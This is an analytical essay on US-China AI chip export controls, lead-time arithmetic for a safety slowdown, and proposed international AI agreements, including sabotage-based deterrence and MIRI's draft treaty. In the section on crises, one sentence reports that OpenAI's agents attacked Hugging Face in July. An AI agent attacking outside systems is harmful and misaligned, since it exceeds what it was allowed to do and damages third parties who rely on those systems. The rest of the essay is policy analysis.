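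The scandal helped three bills that had been stuck for months. On 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval they needed agreed to put them in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. One is the Match Act. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry a way to track their location or inventory, which would also help anyone who later had to count chips under an agreement. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and anything better, and would restrict remote access. Eastland reports that this ban would last at least 18 months, but Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as permanent. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the bill, as first introduced in the House, also gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences.

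### What China can withhold

China produces 99% of the world's raw gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of metals that go into the magnets of missiles, drones and electric motors. Since late 2024 the two governments have answered each other's restrictions several times:

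| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Widens its controls on chips and chipmaking tools | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Announces tariffs on most of the world | Restricts seven rare earths |
| September and October 2025 | Extends its blacklist to companies that listed firms own | Restricts more rare earths |
| November 2025 | Suspends the blacklist extension for a year | Suspends the minerals ban and the October restrictions for a year |
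| November 2026 | Restricts rented computing | Threatens countermeasures, then prolongs its suspensions until January 2027 |

China's leverage has worked at least once. Its 2025 restrictions helped push Washington to back down in the trade war, and the truce that followed included an American export control. The threat remains. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation, as saying that China still requires licences for these minerals and bans sales to American military users. The minerals suspension now runs to 27 January and the wider truce to 10 January, so Beijing can reconsider within weeks of the defence bill's likely passage.

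Leverage from chip controls is likely to last longer than China's leverage from minerals. Other countries have gallium and rare earths in the ground, and could mine and refine more of them within several years if they accepted the cost. Nobody outside ASML has built a working substitute for its best chipmaking machines at commercial scale. But a shortage of rare-earth magnets would stop factories within months, while a shortage of chips slows AI development gradually, so China may be able to do more harm in a short confrontation.

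### How far behind China is

Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models do about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could be up to nine months and cites export controls and the American campaign against distillation among the causes.

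The lag in chips is longer. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* in October 2025 that Huawei's best chip roughly matched Nvidia's H100 on paper and probably did worse in practice. Nvidia had introduced the H100 three years earlier. He thought Huawei was stuck with an old manufacturing process and that a country's total computing power (chip quality times quantity) matters more than its best chip. Of 22 notable models that Chinese companies had developed on their own by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

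80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has 16 times as much total AI computing power as China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study from December 2026, puts the ratio closer to six, partly because it counts everything Chinese companies can use, including chips they rent abroad.

Illegal diversion is harder still to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that 140,000 AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. According to the blog post *Chip Smuggling* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI put the total by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, potentially a third of China's computing power. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion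 of server exports to China. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the difference would pay for about 80,000 chips, so this route would explain only part of Epoch's total.

Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. This fits Rhodium's finding that closing both routes and withdrawing the H200 licences would double the American advantage in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold.

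In a full pause, even Epoch's lowest estimate would be enough for 58 hidden sites of 5,000 chips each.

### How long a lead lasts

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes Amodei's argument that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A short calculation illustrates this limit and how much export controls could raise it.

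Measure progress in months of work at the leader's old pace. The leader starts L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of that pace, while the rival moves at a fraction r of it. The gap then closes by r − s every month, so the rival catches up after

L / (r − s) months.

Suppose a leader is 9 months ahead and slows to half its pace, while a rival moves at the leader's old pace. The rival catches up in 9/0.5 = 18 months. If export controls hold the rival to three quarters of the leader's old pace, the gap closes half as fast and the lead lasts 36 months. If they hold it to half, the rival never catches up.

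The leader gains extra time for safety work equal to how much later it reaches a given level of capability than it would have at full speed. At half speed, it gains half a month for every month that passes.

| Lead | Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Lead lasts | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 50% | 100% | 18 months | 9 months |
| 9 months | 75% | 100% | 36 months | 9 months |
| 9 months | 50% | 90% | 22.5 months | 11 months |
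| 9 months | 50% | 75% | 36 months | 18 months |
| 6.5 months | 50% | 100% | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 6.5 months | 50% | 75% | 26 months | 13 months |

The first two rows support Amodei's rule. If the rival keeps the old pace, the delay equals the lead, no matter how gradually the leader slows down. A nine-month lead would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research if the rival kept the old pace, but it would if the rival slowed to three quarters of that pace.

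The calculation assumes that both sides' progress can be measured on one scale and that their paces stay constant. It also assumes that all the leading American developers slow down together, since one that halved its pace alone would first fall behind the other American developers. Recursive self-improvement would change the result most. If the rival automated its research and doubled its pace from 75% to 150%, the lead would be gone in 9 months.

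If copying makes up for missing chips and brings the rival from 75% back to 90% of the old pace, the lead lasts 22.5 months instead of 36. But a rival can copy only what the leader has already built. Suppose half of the rival's original pace comes from its own research and half from copying, and that copying yields less as the gap shrinks. When the leader drops to half pace, the rival's own research only matches the leader's pace, so only copying narrows the gap. After 18 months, about 3.3 months of the lead would remain, and the rival would keep getting closer without passing. A follower that depends on copying can stay dangerously close behind a slow leader, but it needs its own research to overtake.

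### Whether controls make a slowdown safe

Anthropic has argued for years that chips are the best point of control. One of its executives told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)). In his second pacing essay, Amodei calls for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he supports all three bills in the defence package. As Rhodium summarises the reasoning, if full recursive self-improvement is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too.

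The arithmetic supports this if controls reduce China's pace by a quarter, but that assumption is probably too optimistic. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would be worth about 13 months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months if all four count equally.

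Rhodium compares two American policies up to 2030. Under a commercial approach that lets Chinese companies rent American computing, the American advantage in 2030 is fivefold if China's own chip production grows slowly and threefold if it grows fast. Strict enforcement raises these figures to 17-fold and fivefold, which would add about 5.7 months to the American lead if production grows slowly and 2.4 months if it grows fast. Over three years, that is like holding China to 84% or 93% of the pace it would otherwise keep. If China would otherwise match the leader's old pace, a nine-month lead would last about 26 or 21 months instead of 18, and the delay gained would be 13 or 10 months instead of 9.

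This estimate is rough because the two studies measure computing power differently and a slower leader might also buy fewer chips. It suggests that controls add one to four months to a slowdown, which is useful but much less than the doubling in the simple example.

By the same estimates, copying models through distillation appears to matter more than smuggling chips. The Institute for Progress thinks distillation cuts the 13-month lead about in half, to the six and a half months others have measured. Stopping it completely would therefore add about six and a half months to the lead, roughly twice as much as doubling the gap in chips would. Companies would find it very hard to stop distillation without closing their models to most customers.

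Controls also make a slowdown possible, but they don't make anyone slow down. Trump favours keeping the best chips from China but rejects a slowdown. If controls lengthen the American lead, developers could just as well race for longer, believing they are safe from China. Mowshowitz, who also supports the three bills, thinks the lead is already larger than Amodei believes and that there are ways to manage the risk of China overtaking. If he is right, the main obstacle to a slowdown lies with the US government and American AI companies, and more chip controls would not remove it.

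### Whether controls make agreement harder

The Chinese government sees a slowdown combined with tighter controls as a way to hold China back. In a September essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A foreign ministry spokesman said afterward that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) adds that the commerce ministry accused the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry.

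Officials in Beijing would probably oppose the controls whatever their effect on AI safety, so these statements alone prove little. The two governments' actions are better evidence, and they are mixed. The controls have not prevented modest cooperation. The governments agreed on an incident channel while most of the controls were in force, and their presidents met in Shenzhen despite the November rule. But the Chinese commerce ministry said that rule violated understandings between the two leaders. If Chinese officials believe that, they have less reason to trust an American promise about something more important, such as a limit on training.

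The record also does not show that looser controls would lead to cooperation. When the United States approved H200 sales, it asked for nothing on AI safety and got no concession. A fair test would be to offer chips in return for a limit that both sides could check, but the United States has never done this.

Bauschard raises the more serious danger that a very large American lead could make Chinese leaders think they were running out of time to respond. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that they might then act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development before the lead became permanent. War over Taiwan would also cut the United States off from TSMC's plants there, where Nvidia gets most of its best chips. The danger grows with the lead, so the policy that would make a slowdown safest in the arithmetic above might carry the most risk in other ways.

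Huang and others are partly right that tighter controls push China to build its own chip industry and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Demand from Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips certainly helps Huawei. But China's government was already paying to build a domestic chip industry before 2022, and it turned down the H200 when Washington offered it. Rhodium expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance even if American policy wavers between the two approaches. Controls seem to speed up a policy China would follow anyway, but they also deprive it of the machines it needs for that policy.

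Other outsiders may turn to China's chip industry once it has chips to spare. NDTV reports that Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government and that American officials hurried to prepare a competing offer. A country that can buy from Huawei has less to fear from an American refusal to sell it chips than G42 did in 2024.

Most of the controls on China so far set no conditions that China could meet to have them lifted, so they are denial rather than leverage in the G42 sense. Washington could add conditions, and rented computing would suit that purpose better than chips. A supplier can see roughly how much computing a customer uses and can cut off a customer who breaks an agreement, but it can't take back a chip it has delivered. An offer of rented computing would be worth less to China each year that Huawei's chip production grew.

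## Proposed agreements and how they would treat states that stay out

Unlike most American chip controls on China, an agreement among several states can let outsiders end the restrictions on them by joining. Members could reward states that join, and could refuse to trade with states that stay out or threaten to wreck their AI projects.

### Paying a laggard in technology

In a draft paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) work out when the leader of an AI race could get a laggard to stop racing by giving it technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and inspects them for signs of weapons work.

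The model has two states, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. Each period has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs money.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. Both learn whether the latest discovery has produced transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows beforehand how many discoveries this will take.
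4. The state that is ahead decides how much of its knowledge to give the other.

Discoveries also bring benefits before either state reaches transformative AI. The two states split the benefit of discoveries they both know, and the leader keeps all the benefit of those only it knows. The first state to reach transformative AI gains in every later period, while the other loses.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, cooperation ends for good. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to win, the laggard gets tested technology for free, and accidents are rarer because only one state is experimenting.

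Whether both sides accept the bargain depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one of the paper's examples, both accept when the lead is two discoveries. When the lead is one, the laggard would rather try to win. When it is three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing, because it would probably win anyway. The bargain works only if a lot depends on winning. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per period, the leader had too little to fear from a race and would not share, whatever the size of its lead. The bargain also fails for every size of lead if ordinary AI advances are so profitable that neither side will give up the benefits of acting alone.

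Offering the laggard money can fail where sharing technology works. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to pay it. A laggard that expects this will refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to start racing again.

Stafford and Trager also tested the bargain without monitoring. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret, and only an accident reveals it. The bargain can still hold if transformative AI is probably a long way off, or if accidents are likely or severe. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares one discovery at each scheduled date. An unlucky leader may have nothing to share when a discovery is due, and the bargain then collapses even though nobody cheated. In each version, only one side is unable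 to check the other, so the paper doesn't show that the bargain works when neither side can.

The bargain would ask a great deal of China, which would have to let the United States reach transformative AI first. It doesn't slow the leader, which continues its research every period. Chinese developers already get some American technology through distillation without promising anything in return, so an American offer would have to include something they can't copy, such as chips.

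Sharing can also add to the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, uses a risky technology only if it catches up, so helping it catch up creates a second source of accidents. Between bitter rivals, though, the shared risk can fall when a close laggard catches up.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest real precedent. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Other countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots, and several of them could have built a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then accepted two articles protecting access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. About 40 countries can now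 build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

That record doesn't prove the reward worked, because many of those countries also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a continuing debate in which critics say sharing peaceful nuclear technology has done more harm than good. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one of them also finds that countries that join the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme. AI is a harder case than nuclear power, because a model that writes good software for a bank can also help build its successor.

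### Refusing to trade with outsiders

After India's test, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common export rules. Since 1992 they have generally required a buyer without nuclear weapons to accept inspections at all its nuclear sites, including those it built itself. Stafford and Trager cite research finding that the prospect of getting civilian nuclear technology persuaded some states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

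The rules slowed determined states but did not always stop them. Pakistan built its bomb with centrifuge designs stolen from the Netherlands and parts bought from European companies. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India, which still had not joined the treaty, because the United States wanted closer relations with it. An outsider may be exempted without joining if a leading member values it enough.

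The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had a broader trade ban. Members stopped importing the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member that showed it was obeying the limits could keep trading. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and a fund paid for much of their conversion.

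Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol at first. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and the world has since phased out almost all the chemicals it covers. South Korea, a large exporter of appliances, joined in 1992 partly to protect its markets. It is hard to say how much the protocol's ban on trade with nonmembers achieved by itself, because its fund for developing countries and cheap substitutes for the chemicals also made joining attractive.

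A ban on trade with non-members puts more pressure on them as more countries join. Suppose joining would cost a country 4 units, and losing all its foreign trade in the affected goods would cost it 10. If members account for 30% of that trade, staying out costs 3, so the country stays out. If they account for 50%, staying out costs 5, so it joins, which raises the cost of staying out for every country still outside.

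An AI version could withhold several things:

| What members withhold | Can they take it back later? | How an outsider might manage without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking machines | No, but they can stop repairs and spare parts | Smuggle chips or make its own |
| Rented computing and access to models | Yes, at once | Use models that anyone can download |
| Customers in members' countries | Yes | Sell at home and to other outsiders |
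| Research and training methods | No | Hire people who know them |

The last row is the weakest form of leverage. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that after a single transfer of knowledge about missiles, a state can keep it, use it and pass it on. Access that can be withdrawn is better leverage, but only over states that have no good alternative.

An agreement's leverage over outsiders also depends on who joins first. The United States and Western Europe, which made most ozone-depleting chemicals, belonged to the Montreal Protocol from the start. An AI agreement without the United States or China would leave out most of the best models. An agreement led by both could put heavy pressure on any other country that refused to join.

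### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a harsher approach. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under their proposal, if one state makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They could begin by spying on it and secretly spoiling its training runs, then attack power stations or cooling systems, and finally bomb data centres. Because every major power could do this to the others, none should expect such a bid to succeed. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

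*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that threats to attack rivals' AI projects already exist and that governments should make them more stable. States would say clearly what would provoke an attack, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to know that a project is not a bid for dominance.

AI Frontiers describes sabotage, which doesn't require the target's consent, as a fallback if the United States or China refuses inspection. One country could corrupt the other's training data, attack a key chip supplier, or damage chips much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant.

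The usual objections to sabotage concern timing, effectiveness and escalation. A state would have to strike first, based on a guess about what a rival's model will soon be able to do, whereas each side in the Cold War threatened to retaliate for a nuclear attack that would have been obvious. Suppose that a state would lose 100 if a rival became dominant, and that sabotage carries a 10% risk of a war in which it would lose 200, an expected loss of 20. If sabotage always works, it is worthwhile when the state thinks the rival has more than a 20% chance of becoming dominant. But a state that attacked whenever it saw a 20% chance would be wrong about four times out of five. If sabotage works only half the time, the threshold rises to 40%, and the state may wait too long.

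Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, and Iran soon replaced them. A developer with backups of its model could resume training elsewhere. The threat of sabotage gives every developer a reason to hide or bury its data centres, which would make it harder to reach an agreement that relies on inspections later.

For most other countries, this kind of deterrence works in one direction. The United States or China could probably sabotage a project in Brazil, but Brazil could do little about an American or Chinese one.

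### A coalition led by Washington and Beijing

In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, drafted an agreement that combines reward, exclusion and threat. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the computing power of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

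The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit others. Members would treat outsiders in roughly this order:

1. Offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they join.
2. Deny them AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and try to stop smuggling.
3. Apply diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions.
4. If a state still works towards superintelligence, use other means to disrupt its project.

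Outsiders matter a great deal under this plan because the pause could last for decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Denying chips to outsiders would work less well each year as their training methods improved. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given result falls to a third every year. If that continued, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years. The draft therefore bans some AI research as well as large training runs. Members can enforce the research ban at home, but stopping a few hundred researchers in a country that has not joined is much harder. The coalition's last resort would then be the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks,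 Schmidt and Wang describe, with many of the same problems.

The plan would be most effective against small outsiders and least effective if the United States or China left, because either could take its chips, models and allies with it. Other countries might also object to two governments deciding which projects to disrupt on their territory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist and that the full version would give up America's lead in AI. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

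### What states without frontier developers can do

Countries that depend on American or Chinese technology have reason not to annoy its suppliers. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, says that middle powers have become less keen on strict rules because they worry about losing access.

One response is to depend less on others. In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, compares computing power to the essential supplies a country keeps in reserve, and says this has nothing to do with the race for frontier AI. Having its own data centres would make Europe harder to threaten, but would not give it influence over what OpenAI or DeepSeek trains.

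On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway organised. The signatories asked for mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation from companies, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models pass certain thresholds.

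The call is not binding and sets no thresholds, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. InfoCom's Greek report *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) says the organisers deliberately did not ask for a slowdown. Stubb hopes to bring in the United States and China, and would personally like a new UN body modelled on the IAEA. Støre looks to the G7 and the G20 to advance the talks.

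The IAEA has nuclear technology to offer and a treaty that gives it sites to inspect. The proposed institution would depend on its signatories for technology to offer and sites to inspect. The Netherlands is home to ASML, Germany makes the mirrors in ASML's best machines, and the United Arab Emirates is building very large data centres. These signatories would have real leverage if they made access to what they control conditional on safety rules. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are just as important to the supply of chips, did not sign, and the Dutch government has usually given way when Washington pressed it about ASML.

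Access to customers may be easier to use as leverage. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, French president Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to sell in signatories' markets (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). This would give the Paris Call the leverage it has lacked so far. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants to make the right to cut off a model in an emergency a condition of buying it. A company could stop selling in Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, but would find it much harder to give up the European Union, which has about 450 million.

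At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and help for countries that can't yet carry out the safeguards. The next day he told the Security Council that governments also needed common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

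A statement of principles is possible within a year, but a body with inspection rights is much less likely. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about 18 months to get from the superpowers' agreement on its core to the General Assembly's approval, even with both superpowers pushing for it. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the work.

The Barbados summit did produce the beginnings of a reward for poorer countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed shared regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. This could let governments test models in their own languages, in which AI is often less safe, though it would not be enough to train a frontier model.

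In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would share technology, according to the American think tank NIPP. If members could get good models and computing power from China with few safety conditions, a group with stricter rules would have less leverage over them.

### Whether only a crisis will move the main powers

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits will help. They argue that the United States sees no reason to bind its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them whenever it wants, and that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights. They expect rapid progress only after a disaster, such as an AI failure that freezes financial markets, forces governments to act. Governments agreed on new nuclear safety rules after the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and set up the Financial Stability Board after the financial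 crisis of 2008.

The events of 2026 partly support them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a moderate shock that seems to have produced a modest agreement. Within about two months, Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel, but neither accepted a limit on development.

The Montreal Protocol is a partial exception. Governments signed it before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole, although the hole's discovery two years earlier had alarmed those governments. Replacing the chemicals also turned out to be fairly cheap, whereas giving up frontier AI would not be.

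A crisis can also make cooperation harder. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. If an AI agent crippled a power grid, the victim's government might blame a rival instead of seeking talks. They therefore recommend preparing treaty texts, shutdown procedures and lines of communication in advance. That is sensible even if cooperation does not require a crisis, since negotiators could use the same texts without one. But no preparation would help if humanity could not recover from the first serious loss of control.

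### Fitting a treaty to China's institutions

Even a willing Chinese government would struggle to carry out some of the proposed treaties. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians and can shut down training runs or dissolve companies. In China the Communist Party has authority over every regulator, so such an agency is hard to imagine.

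In China's civil nuclear industry, IAEA inspectors work alongside agencies that belong to party-led ministries. An AI treaty could likewise require competent regulators and evidence that foreigners can check, without requiring those regulators to be politically independent.

Local government is another weak point. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect local industry, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Officials who rely on an AI company for growth and prestige might also help it hide a training run. American intelligence could then discover a breach unknown to the Chinese leadership. A treaty that let the other side resume racing at once would punish Beijing for a local official's cheating. It would be better to give the central government a short deadline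 to stop the run and let inspectors confirm that it has stopped.

China may also have less reason to comply as Huawei makes more chips. Negotiators would therefore need to offer benefits that stay valuable for longer than access to American chips, such as access to foreign customers or a share in the gains from later, safer models.

Chinese negotiators also have good reason to worry about American institutions. A formal treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate. Without them, a president can offer only a promise that the next president may cancel, as Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI.
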